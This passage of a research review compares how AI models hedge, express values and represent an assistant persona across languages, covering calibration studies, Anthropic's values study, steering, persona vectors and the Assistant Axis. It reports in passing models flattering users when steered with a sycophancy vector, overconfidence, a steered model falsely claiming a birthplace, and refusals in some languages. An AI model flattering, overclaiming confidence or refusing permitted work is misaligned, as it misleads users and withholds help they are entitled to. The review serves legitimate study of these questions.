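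The effect of rewriting also depends on the original text. Four of the five models made the least certain scientific sentences more certain in 50 to 75 per cent of cases. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) similarly found that texts with different levels of certainty converged on moderate confidence as AI systems relayed them to one another. If translation has the same effect, the four-text design can't fully correct for it. Translation would remove more hedging from a heavily hedged Japanese reply than from a confident English one, so the difference in hedging between the two languages would look smaller than it is.

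Translated replies are therefore a poor measure of hedging. It would be better to show native speakers the original replies, ask how likely each claim seems to be true, and compare their estimates with the share of claims that are true. This would measure the strength and calibration of the hedging without a translator, though it would need many readers in every language.

### Does a hedge reflect doubt inside the model?

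A model might use a word like "possible" differently from people and still use it consistently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared models with human norms and found that models ranked probability words in the same order as people but gave them higher probabilities. The gap between models and people can also vary with language or culture. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT models agreed with people on some English words and that models diverged from people in Chinese contexts.

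Hedges can still be useful despite differences like these. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled average human interpretations of 115 expressions and used them to predict whether models' answers were correct. The predictions beat chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but did worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on a set of mathematics problems. The models were instructed to express their uncertainty, so the results may not hold for spontaneous hedges.

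Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, asked whether models at least use hedges consistently by their own standards. They tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they had the model answer the question again several times and measured the share of new answers that did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged these confidence levels for each hedge. If "perhaps" appeared in three sentences with confidence levels of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its average would be 0.7. A high average doesn't show that the sentences are true, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

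Within one set of questions, a model's average confidence when it used a hedge predicted its confidence in new sentences with that hedge fairly well, with typical errors of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different set, the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The averages for different hedges were also close together, so a model's choice between "perhaps" and "probably" revealed little about its confidence.

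Most models ranked their expressions in a similar order from one set of questions to another, but much of this agreement came from including unhedged sentences in the ranking. When Liu and Cohan removed those sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for Qwen3 1.7B. For most models, then, the choice of hedge is less informative than whether the model hedges at all.

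A model's hedging can also change without a matching change in its uncertainty. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, recorded the internal numerical states of three small models as they processed questions. For each model, they subtracted the average state for questions it answered confidently from the average for questions it answered tentatively. The difference is a pattern of numbers called an activation direction. Adding it to the model's internal state made the answers more tentative, and subtracting it made them more assertive.

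Ji and colleagues compared this expressed doubt with how much the meaning of a model's answers varied when it answered the same question repeatedly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on one set of trivia questions and only 0.05 on another. When the researchers adjusted the direction so that expressed doubt better matched this variation, confident false answers fell by about 30 per cent on average across the models. Llama also declined to answer in 28 per cent of cases, up from 19.

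### A habit of wording or a disposition?

All the evidence on internal confidence so far comes from English. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) looked for signs of doubt that languages share. They trained a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal states, to predict whether the model's answers to French questions were correct. They then used the probe on other languages without retraining it.

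The scores below are for Qwen3 8B on one set of factual questions. Each score is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Language of the questions | Score of the probe trained on French |
|---|---|
| French | 0.82 |
| Spanish | 0.82 |
| Russian | 0.80 |
| Polish | 0.73 |
| English | 0.70 |
| Japanese | 0.64 |

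Several languages therefore share some of the internal signal that an answer is likely to be wrong. The signal is still far from identical across languages, since a probe trained on Japanese scored about 0.87 when tested in Japanese, while one trained on French scored 0.64 on the same test.

Kyriakou and colleagues also asked Qwen3 8B to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Its Japanese ratings scored 0.67 at separating right from wrong answers, slightly better than the French probe. But the ratings missed the model's actual accuracy by an average of 72 points in Japanese and 59 in Spanish. The model answered only 12 per cent of the Japanese questions correctly, so nearly all of the Japanese gap was overconfidence.

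Training can also change a model's confidence in languages that the training doesn't include. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* reports 2026 experiments in which training models to follow instructions made them overconfident in low-resource languages absent from the training data, without making them more accurate. The models can't have learned this overconfidence from stock phrases in those languages. But the experiments measured confidence in predictions, not hedging, so they don't show that a habit of writing "perhaps" would spread the same way.

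How often a model hedges, and which hedges it uses, therefore look mostly like habits of wording. GPT-4o adjusted its hedges to each language, paraphrasing often changes them, and they are only a weak guide to how consistent a model's answers are. The underlying signal that an answer is likely to be wrong depends less on the language, but it reflects what the model knows more than its character. A model with a cautious character would act on that signal by telling the user about the doubt. This is closer to candour, one of the values that the next section compares across languages.

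Researchers could test that disposition without counting hedges. They could withhold the renewal figures from the bakery's plan and see whether the model asks for them in English, Spanish and Japanese before it comments on the forecast. They could then supply the figures and see whether it stops asking. A model that asked only when the figures were missing, in all three languages, would show caution that doesn't depend on how often it writes "I think".

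## Does a model express the same values in every language?

Anthropic compared the values Claude expresses in different languages, including candour, in a July 2026 study of 309,815 real conversations. The researchers looked for value expression, meaning any value that a reader could identify in a reply, such as honesty or encouragement. This is broader than counting hedges, because a model can express honesty by correcting a sales figure as well as by writing "I'm not sure".

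### How Anthropic reduced thousands of values to four axes

The list of values came from *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study at the company that extracted 3,307 values from conversations with Claude 3 and 3.5 models. For the new study, the researchers grouped values with similar meanings by hand, reducing the list to 339.

They then sampled conversations in which the user asked for something subjective, such as advice or feedback. They took roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. For each conversation, Claude marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in the model's replies. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

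At this point each conversation had 339 yes-or-no labels, too many to compare one by one. But some labels tend to occur together. Replies that Claude labelled "warm" often also had the label "encouraging", and less often "rigorous". A technique called dimensionality reduction uses such patterns to replace many labels with a few numbers. Each number is the conversation's position on an axis, and every label shifts that position towards one end or the other, some much more than others.

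| Axis | Values at one end | Values at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth or rigour | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance |
| Candour or execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results orientation, optimisation |

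The two ends of an axis are not always opposites. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that warmer conversations tended to show less rigour, but that candour and execution could appear in the same conversation.

The researchers also controlled for the task, the topic and the user's own values. Otherwise Claude might have seemed warmer in Hindi only because more Hindi speakers had asked for comfort. The four axes account for 15 per cent of the variation that remained after these controls. If the 339 values had varied independently of one another, any four axes would have accounted for only about 1 per cent, so the patterns are real, but most of the differences in values between conversations lie outside the four axes.

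### Differences between models and between languages

Anthropic reports each model's average position on an axis in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual conversations are spread along that axis. Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution (0.24) and depth (0.23). Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth (0.17), deference (0.14) and brevity (0.14). Opus 4.6 was nearer the middle, leaning slightly towards rigour, deference and brevity.

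These differences between models are small compared with those between conversations. On the axis from deference to caution, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 are 0.38 standard deviations apart. If the positions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 one about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for two identical models. A user would hardly notice this in one conversation but might over hundreds. The profiles match what users and Anthropic's staff say about the models. This is somewhat reassuring, though the staff already knew what character they had tried to give each model.

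The values Claude expressed differed most between languages on two axes, warmth versus rigour and candour versus execution. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. It leaned furthest towards candour in Dutch, where it more readily admitted its own errors, and furthest towards execution in Indonesian. Languages differed less on deference versus caution and depth versus brevity, although Claude was most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic. Differences between Claude models were largest on these two axes, so changing the language does not simply make one Claude model resemble another.

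The warmth axis combines the manner of a reply with its content. In Hindi and Arabic, the warm behaviour included polite language and humour, which are mostly manner, but also praise for the user's ideas, which makes a claim about them. The English and Russian conversations stood out for challenging assumptions, correcting details and asking for evidence, which are mainly content. A Hindi reply to the bakery owner that is further towards warmth on the axis may contain the same warning about the lease with more friendly phrases around it, or it may contain no warning, and both replies could have the same position.

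The labels may also be biased. The Decoder reports that they were assigned by Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study. Zhou and colleagues found that Hindi scored unusually high in ratings of quality, and a similar bias here could make Hindi replies look warmer than they are. Anthropic checked for this by having 800 conversations translated into eight languages and labelled again, but could not rule out some remaining bias.

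Finally, different people were having different conversations in each language. Anthropic has not yet separated the effect of language from other possible influences, including users' age, profession and region, and subtler differences in their tone. Someone in Delhi who writes to Claude in English may differ in many ways from someone who writes in Hindi. To isolate the effect of language, researchers have to ask a model the same question in several languages.

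### Separating the language from the country

A language's effect on a model's answers is easy to confuse with the effect of the country that language suggests. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, separated the two effects by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas. In one, the user's family is pressing for an arranged marriage, and in another the user must decide whether to report a relative to the authorities.

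The models received each dilemma in English or in the language of one of nine countries, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". An English baseline without a country stood for the United States. Two other models scored the 840 replies from 1 (advice that put family and community first) to 5 (advice that put the individual first). The table gives scores averaged across the three models. The English baseline scored 4.23.

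| Language and country | Local language, no country stated | Local language, country stated | English, country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| Mandarin, China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Spanish, Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Japanese, Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| German, Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| Average of all nine countries | 3.94 | 3.74 | 3.71 |

The user's stated country affected the advice more than the language did. Advice to a user who wrote in Spanish scored 4.05, and adding "I am from Mexico" lowered the score to 3.52. Once the user had mentioned Mexico, writing in English instead of Spanish made almost no difference. Across the nine countries, stating the country lowered the average score for prompts in the local language by 0.20 points. With the country stated, the choice of language changed the average by only 0.03 points.

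That small average combines effects in opposite directions. With the country stated in both cases, using the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points less individualist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice became 0.09 points more individualist, but that change was not statistically significant.

Shifts of this size might come from the judges. Nigeria provides a rough check because its local language in the study was English. The Nigerian prompts that didn't name a country had the same wording as the American baseline, yet the replies scored 4.17 and 4.23. A judge that was simply stricter or more lenient in some languages could explain either model's shift, but it would have moved Claude's and Gemini's scores in the same direction, so it can't explain the 0.28-point gap between the shifts. The two models therefore probably respond differently to the local language,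 though we can't tell how much each model's scores moved because of it.

The evidence for the country effect also has a weakness. Jeripity Venkata measured the effect's size for each model against an American baseline of only ten replies per model, and for Claude the margin of error includes zero. Formal Hindi may also sound more deferential than casual English, whatever the advice. This could explain part of the difference between languages, but not why stating the country in English also changed the scores.

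### The same dilemma in six languages

How much language affected models' ratings of Chinese social values depended heavily on the model. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used dilemmas about 12 values from an official Chinese list, including harmony, patriotism, freedom and the rule of law. Each dilemma offered one action that upheld the value and another that sacrificed it, usually for short-term or personal gain. People checked the translations from Chinese into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish. Four open models then rated how closely the action that upheld the value resembled what they would choose. The table gives average ratings, converted to a 100-point scale, for the four languages with published averages.

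| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

The two Qwen models' ratings varied by no more than 5 points across languages, while Mistral's varied by nearly 28. Mistral's support for Chinese social values was lowest in Chinese, though it should have been highest there if using a language simply brought out the values of its speakers. Mistral's developers trained it mainly on English, so it may have understood the Chinese dilemmas less well.

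Mistral's answer to one question changed greatly with the language. The model plays the governor of a mountainous county and must say whether it would approve a tourist development that could harm wildlife, on the grounds that the county should be free to choose how it grows. On a scale from 0 to 4, Mistral gave this action 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. Its Chinese explanation was that growth should not harm the environment, while its Russian one emphasized freedom of decision and the economy. Losing a few softening phrases in translation could not produce that reversal. But Xu and colleagues chose the example to illustrate a model that was unusually sensitive to language, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

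Qwen3 8B's priorities hardly changed between languages. A second measure was how likely the model was to choose the action that upheld each value over the alternative. The average ranged from 61.7 to 62.7 per cent across Chinese, English, Japanese and Russian. In all four, the model was most likely to uphold justice, at about 70 per cent, and least likely to uphold freedom or democracy, at 55 to 58 per cent. Its choices therefore varied much more between values than between languages.

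*GYROval* (2026) reports a similar pattern across eleven models. When the models answered the same items about cultural values in translation, changing the language shifted their scores but barely changed their order. A model that scored as more secular than others in one language usually did so in another.

### Verdicts without any tone

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked models to vote yes or no on 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026. A yes-or-no vote can't vary in warmth, so any change in it is a change of verdict. The Swiss government publishes an information booklet for each vote in German, French, Italian and Romansh, so Barmettler didn't need to translate anything. In the main comparison, the models read only the booklet's short summary.

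The first column of figures below shows how often a model gave the same answer in every language it answered in. The second estimates how often this would happen by chance, given how often the model voted yes in each language and, for Mistral, how often it refused to answer in Romansh.

| Model | Same vote in every language (%) | Expected by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8 | 13 |
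| Grok 4.20 | 83.3 | 61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3 | 20 |
| Mistral Large | 50.0 | 23 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude voted yes about half the time, so their consistency across languages is strong evidence of stable verdicts. Grok's consistency is weaker evidence, because it voted no on nearly everything. Llama voted yes on 94 per cent of the proposals in Italian but 54 per cent in French. Mistral's share of yes votes was 17 per cent in German and 82 per cent in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42 per cent of the Romansh questions.

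Memorisation could explain some of the stability. GPT-5.4's votes in German matched the actual results 97.9 per cent of the time, and a model that has memorised how the Swiss voted will give the same answer in any language. Barmettler compared votes held before and after the models' release dates, where these were known, and found no significant drop in agreement with the results. But few votes took place after the releases, so the comparison doesn't rule out memorisation.

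French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss often vote differently, so a model that had learned each community's politics should reproduce the divide. The models' shifts between French and German did not follow it. The sample is small, but it does not support the idea that Llama and Mistral were adapting to their readers.

A model that reasons before it answers may give similar verdicts across languages because it always reasons in the same one. Piper (2025), in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, noticed that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked a question in another language in the chat window, it reasoned in English and then translated its conclusion. The language of the question might then affect little besides the wording of the reply. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, tested this by combining English and Chinese moral dilemmas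 with instructions to reason in either language. Across 13 models, the language of the written reasoning accounted for about twice as much of the variation in judgements as the language of the dilemma. A model that seems consistent could therefore become less so if a developer had it reason in the user's language. Measurements inside the model would be needed to tell whether the internal states behind the reasoning also differ between languages.

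### Which values stayed the same

Piper's own small experiment covered the kind of advice people ask for. She paid people to translate 15 questions into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, then asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model each question three times per language. When a woman wrote that her husband had hit her during an argument, every model in every language told her it was not her fault and suggested a hotline or support organisation. The models also consistently rejected the idea that a son's education matters more than a daughter's.

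Open-ended questions produced more variation. When asked which qualities children should learn, GPT-4o put good manners first in Chinese, but tolerance and respect first in English. DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance and respect in Chinese, which is evidence against attributing GPT-4o's answer to Chinese culture. Piper concluded that people are too quick to attribute random variation to culture.

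In an informal 2026 test, two Claude models (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini) rated sensitive topics from 0 to 100 for their importance and benefit to society. Arabic prompts generally lowered the scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion and raised those for religion. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech changed comparatively little. The test covered only four languages and a short list of topics, and Sonnet 4.6 refused to answer at all in Hindi.

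The lower scores for homosexuality in Arabic seem to conflict with one of Piper's results. She asked what a parent who disapproves of homosexuality should say to a gay son, and GPT-4o recommended openness and support in every language, including Arabic. The two results came from different models, which may fully explain the conflict, but a model could also lower an abstract rating and still give the same advice. Barmettler found a comparable gap within German, where models agreed most with left-wing parties on a political questionnaire but mostly with centrist ones on the referendums. An abstract rating is therefore a poor substitute for checking what a model advises.

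In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared the answers of an older model, GPT-4o-mini, with people's answers to surveys of human values. They asked it whether various acts could ever be justified, using the survey's wording in each country's languages. The model's answers condemned bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging almost everywhere. Its answers on divorce, abortion and euthanasia varied less between countries than people's do, and clustered near those typical of Western countries, but its answers on political violence varied more than people's.

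Together, the tests show that the language of a prompt can change the values a model expresses, and that the effect depends on the model. The most stable values included equality between the sexes, opposition to domestic violence, basic civic honesty and, in the advice that Jeripity Venkata collected, respect for personal autonomy. Sexual morality, religion and the balance of warmth and rigour varied more. This is only a rough pattern, because the studies used different models and questions. Some values may also be stable because the question leaves little room for disagreement. Few models would defend bribery in any language, but honest advisers can reasonably differ on how gently to criticise a business plan.

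### Is variation a fault?

Anthropic doesn't know what causes the variation and isn't yet sure how much of it is desirable. One possible cause is that training Claude to express consistent values works better in languages with plenty of data. Another is that some languages are overrepresented in certain kinds of text, such as professional writing, which may reflect different values. The company acknowledges that it did not deliberately choose these differences, so nobody can defend them as considered adaptations to users' needs. They could still suit the people who encounter them.

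Variation between languages is hardest to defend when it affects what users learn. Claude was more likely to correct details and ask for evidence in English than in Hindi, even with task and topic controlled for. If those corrections are missing from the Hindi replies, Hindi speakers are getting a less honest service and can't easily find out. Medicine offers a more serious example, in which the difference seems to benefit no one. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which GPT-4o and Qwen3 rated depression as less severe when prompted in Chinese than in English.

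Piper also objects to variation on moral grounds. She thinks a model is right to support a daughter's education, and sees no reason for it to answer differently for people who disagree. She likes the idea that people everywhere share one reality when they talk to the same model. Vicario and colleagues are more worried about that. They consider consistency desirable where outside evidence can settle the answer. But they warn that when moral judgements depend on a society's own norms, a model that gives everyone the same ones may flatten real differences between cultures.

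Defenders of variation can also argue that the same wording affects readers differently across languages. A blunt correction that one reader finds helpful may seem contemptuous to another, who may then ignore good advice. A Hindi-speaking owner might understand "you may want to look at the renewals again" to mean everything that a Russian-speaking owner understands from "your forecast is wrong". A labeller looking for open correction would then record less rigour in Hindi, although both owners had received the same warning.

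Sometimes the content itself should vary. Bui and colleagues note that American and German-speaking doctors use different tools to assess fracture risk in osteoporosis, so the best answer depends on where the patient lives. They also discuss a study in which a chatbot for Indian women lost points on a standard medical benchmark because its dietary advice didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States.

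But these are differences between places, and a user's language is a poor guide to where they are. A question in Spanish may come from Madrid, Buenos Aires or rural Oaxaca. This weakens the case for changing content according to language alone, since a model can use the country if the user mentions it and ask for it when it matters. The case for adapting manner is less affected, because how polite a sentence sounds depends directly on the language, though speakers of the same language can have different expectations.

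Professionals disagree about whether a model should answer medical questions identically in every language or reflect the medical approaches of the culture whose language is in use. Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States, and found that 61 per cent of language-technology researchers and 54 per cent of medical professionals preferred identical answers, compared with only 19 per cent of anthropologists. Among medical professionals, support ranged from 65 per cent in Germany to 43 per cent in the United States.

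The question made people choose between two all-or-nothing positions. A doctor who wanted the same diagnosis everywhere but a different bedside manner had no option that fit, and the researchers can't tell whether respondents were thinking of content, communication or both. Much of the apparent disagreement might disappear if the question asked separately about what a reply says and how it says it. The researchers also found no study testing which approach leads to better outcomes for patients.

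### A test with one business plan

An experiment could make this separation by adapting Anthropic's example of the Hindi and Russian speakers. Suppose both speakers live in Toronto and want to open the same subscription bakery. They share a city so that the right advice on rents and leases doesn't depend on the language, and because a stated country can affect the advice more than the language does.

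The experimenters would write a fact sheet for each of two versions of the plan. The strong version has a year of real renewal figures. The weak one assumes that every subscriber renews and commits the owner to a five-year lease. Native speakers of Hindi and Russian would each write a natural request from each fact sheet, so that no request is a translation of another. The model would answer each of the four requests 50 times, in fresh conversations, to show how much its replies to the same request vary.

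Native speakers who had not seen the plans would then read the replies in the original language. One group would report whether the reply mentions the renewal problem, whether it advises signing the lease, and, based on the reply, how likely the bakery is to succeed. A separate group would rate how warm the reply is compared with what they would expect from a good adviser in their language. The verdict would come from the model's ordinary reply, not from a choice between listed options as in Won and Hu's study.

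Suppose the readers find the Hindi replies warmer. The invented figures below show three things that this could mean.

| Replies | Estimated chance of success, strong plan (%) | Estimated chance of success, weak plan (%) | Replies advising the weak plan's owner to wait (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 75 | 35 | 90 |
| Hindi, if only the tone differs | 75 | 35 | 90 |
| Hindi, if every plan sounds better | 85 | 45 | 90 |
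| Hindi, if the verdict differs | 80 | 70 | 40 |

If only the tone differs, the Hindi-speaking owner gets a kinder reply but learns the same things. If every plan sounds 10 points better, the owner becomes too optimistic but can still tell a strong plan from a weak one, and the advice about the lease stays the same. In the last case, warmth replaces the criticism, so the two plans seem almost equally promising. Most owners of the weak one would hear no reason not to sign the lease.

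Hindi-speaking and Russian-speaking readers might also differ in how optimistic they are about any bakery. To check this, researchers could show the Hindi-speaking readers some of the Russian replies translated into Hindi. If those readers also gave the weak plan a 70 per cent chance after reading these translations, the difference would come from the readers or the translation rather than from the model.

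Because the fact sheets establish which problems each plan has, the experimenters wouldn't have to treat the Russian replies as the standard. They could also find that the model is too harsh in Russian and invents faults in the strong plan.

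## Is there one assistant character inside the model, or one per language?

If the Hindi-speaking bakery owner gets a warmer reply than the Russian-speaking one, the model might have a separate assistant character for each language, or it might have a single character whose manner changes with the language. Either arrangement could produce the same replies, so we can't tell which is right by reading them. Researchers can look inside open models such as Qwen and Llama, because anyone can download them and record their internal states as they generate text.

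### How a trait becomes a direction

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. After every layer, its internal state for that token is a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. We can treat this list as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, just as two numbers give a point on a map. Ji and colleagues found a direction for hedging in this space by subtracting one average state from another, and the same method works for character traits.

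For warmth, researchers subtract the average for cool replies from the average for warm ones. Each reply also has a topic, a length and a vocabulary, but if both groups answer the same questions, most of those differences cancel out. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, used this method for concepts such as fairness and truthfulness in 16 languages. For *N* pairs of contrasting texts, their formula is

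*v* = (1/*N*) Σ (*r*⁺ − *r*⁻)

where *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the activations for the two texts in a pair, and *v* is the activation direction.

Suppose that a model's state consisted of only two numbers. With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

| Language | Average state, warm replies | Average state, cool replies | Direction (warm minus cool) | Length of direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
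| English | (7, 5) | (3, 2) | (4, 3) | 5 |
| Italian | (6, 7) | (3, 3) | (3, 4) | 5 |
| Hindi | (4, 3) | (4, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match. We multiply the matching numbers, add the results and divide by the product of the lengths. For English (4, 3) and Italian (3, 4), this gives (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. For English and Hindi (0, 2), it gives (4 × 0 + 3 × 2) / (5 × 2), or 0.6. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions. Length doesn't affect the result, so (8, 6) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 1.

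In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions chosen at random would almost always have a similarity close to 0, so 0.6 would be a strong resemblance, even though it would be a poor match in two dimensions.

Steering a model means adding some multiple of a direction to its activations while it writes. In the example, adding the English direction (4, 3) to the average cool English state (3, 2) gives (7, 5), the average warm state. If the replies become warmer, the direction helps produce warmth and isn't just a by-product of it.

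In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated this procedure for character traits. Their system starts from a written description of a trait, generates prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite, and computes the difference in activations, which they call a persona vector. They worked mainly on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and a tendency to make things up, and also tested politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. When they steered a model with the sycophancy vector, it began to flatter the user.

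### The Assistant Axis

The default assistant has many traits at once. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that would capture the whole character. They had three open models play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. For every role, each model answered 240 questions under five different prompts. One question was about how it viewed people who take credit for others' work. A model judge then identified the replies that stayed in role, and the researchers averaged the activations for each role.

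The roles differed most along one line, with fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The models' default assistant state was very close to the consultants' end. The researchers defined a direction, the Assistant Axis, by subtracting the average of all the roles from the average default state.

Steering models along the axis changed their behaviour. Asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, Qwen 3 32B normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but when steered away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering in that direction made some models write mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant end made harmful replies less common.

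Lu and colleagues also used the axis to keep models in character. They set a minimum position on it and moved a model's state back up whenever it fell below. This method, called activation capping, reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent with the best settings, without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability.

The Assistant Axis combines many traits, such as "transparent" and "grounded" towards the assistant end and "enigmatic" and "dramatic" towards the other. A model could therefore have similar Assistant Axes in two languages and still represent a single trait, such as warmth, differently in each.

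### Concepts that languages share

There is good evidence that models use some of the same internal mechanisms in different languages. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) examines whether Claude contains a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude". When the researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, they found features (recurring patterns of internal activity) shared across English, French and Chinese.

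But a shared pattern might play no part in producing the answer. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Meanings Meet* by moving a concept from one translation task into another. In their example, they record the activations of EuroLLM, a small model, while it translates "mill" from Spanish into English and from Polish into Russian. They average those activations and insert them while the model translates the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. If the model writes "moulin", the French for "mill", the inserted activations carried the concept without fixing the output language.

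For most pairs of languages, this method produced the intended word at least as often as asking the model to translate the word normally. Some of the improvement came from resolving ambiguity rather than from better translation. The French "avocat", for example, can mean lawyer or avocado, and averaging over languages without that ambiguity pushed the model towards "attorney". The method worked best with English as the output language, then Chinese, then Russian, which is roughly the order of their shares of the training data.

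*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that languages share representations even in models trained without English or any other dominant language. Changing a small set of features in the final layers was enough to change the output language. In a study of value concepts, Xu and colleagues similarly found that the directions for different languages were most alike in the middle layers and less alike near the input and output.

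But Körner and colleagues tested only nouns, and a word like "mill" means much the same in Estonian and French. Ideas of a helpful adviser may differ more between languages, and so may the text from which a model learns them.

### Thirty-one versions of the axis

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) is the most direct test so far. The researchers extracted the Assistant Axis of Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages. They had GPT-5.6 Sol translate 30 of the original roles and 50 of the original questions from English. Qwen answered in each language, both in role and as itself. A model judge selected the replies that were fully in role, and the researchers then subtracted averages as Lu and colleagues had done.

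Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. The Swahili axis is therefore about 68 degrees from the English one, and the Spanish axis about 24 degrees.

Repeating the extraction in the same language shows how much of this difference is noise. A model's replies vary from run to run, so two extractions give slightly different directions. Two English runs had a similarity of 0.969, and two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. The Swahili runs agree closely enough that noise alone probably doesn't explain their low similarity to English.

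If noise were the only difference between the English and Swahili axes, and errors in separate runs were independent, their similarity would be about √(0.969 × 0.886), or 0.93. The measured value is far lower, and correcting it for noise raises it only to about 0.41. This correction doesn't rule out errors that affect every run. For example, if the translator chose a Swahili word for "genie" or "consultant" with the wrong associations, both Swahili runs would contain the same mistake.

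Yoo and colleagues then compared the axes with each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text. They also extracted an assistant direction with a second method, based on the persona vector method and using only five contrasting roles. The table shows the average similarity to the English direction under each method.

| Share of web pages | Number of languages | Assistant Axis | Persona vector method |
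|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 11 | 0.846 | 0.918 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Under 0.1% | 9 | 0.577 | 0.713 |

Both methods ranked the three groups in the same order, but the second gave all three higher similarity to English. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than any single estimate of how similar two languages' assistants are.

Languages with more web text also had longer axes, meaning that Qwen's ordinary assistant state was further from its role-playing states. A language's share of web text had a correlation of 0.904 with axis length and 0.774 with similarity to English.

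Qwen was worse at playing roles in languages with little text, which might explain the difference. The judge accepted 82 per cent of its role-playing replies in the best-resourced group but only 38 per cent in the least-resourced. However, the correlations hardly changed when the researchers included the rejected replies. They also ruled out similarity of vocabulary to English as the main cause. Tokenisation may explain part of the difference, because models split words from rare languages into more pieces, and averaging over many pieces could alter the direction. After the researchers allowed for this, web share still predicted similarity, but so did the number of pieces.

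Yoo and colleagues estimated which words each axis makes the model more likely to produce. In 30 of the 31 languages, the top-ranked word was one of five English plurals, most often "recommendations" or "policies". This suggests that most of the axes separate advice and practical help from role-play, even when they point in noticeably different directions.

### Where the assistant starts

The researchers also measured where Qwen's default state in each language lay along the English axis. It was generally further from the assistant end in languages with less web text (correlation 0.831). English was the only language in which it was above the minimum that Lu and colleagues had set for activation capping. A cap designed for English would therefore interfere with Qwen's ordinary replies in all 30 other languages.

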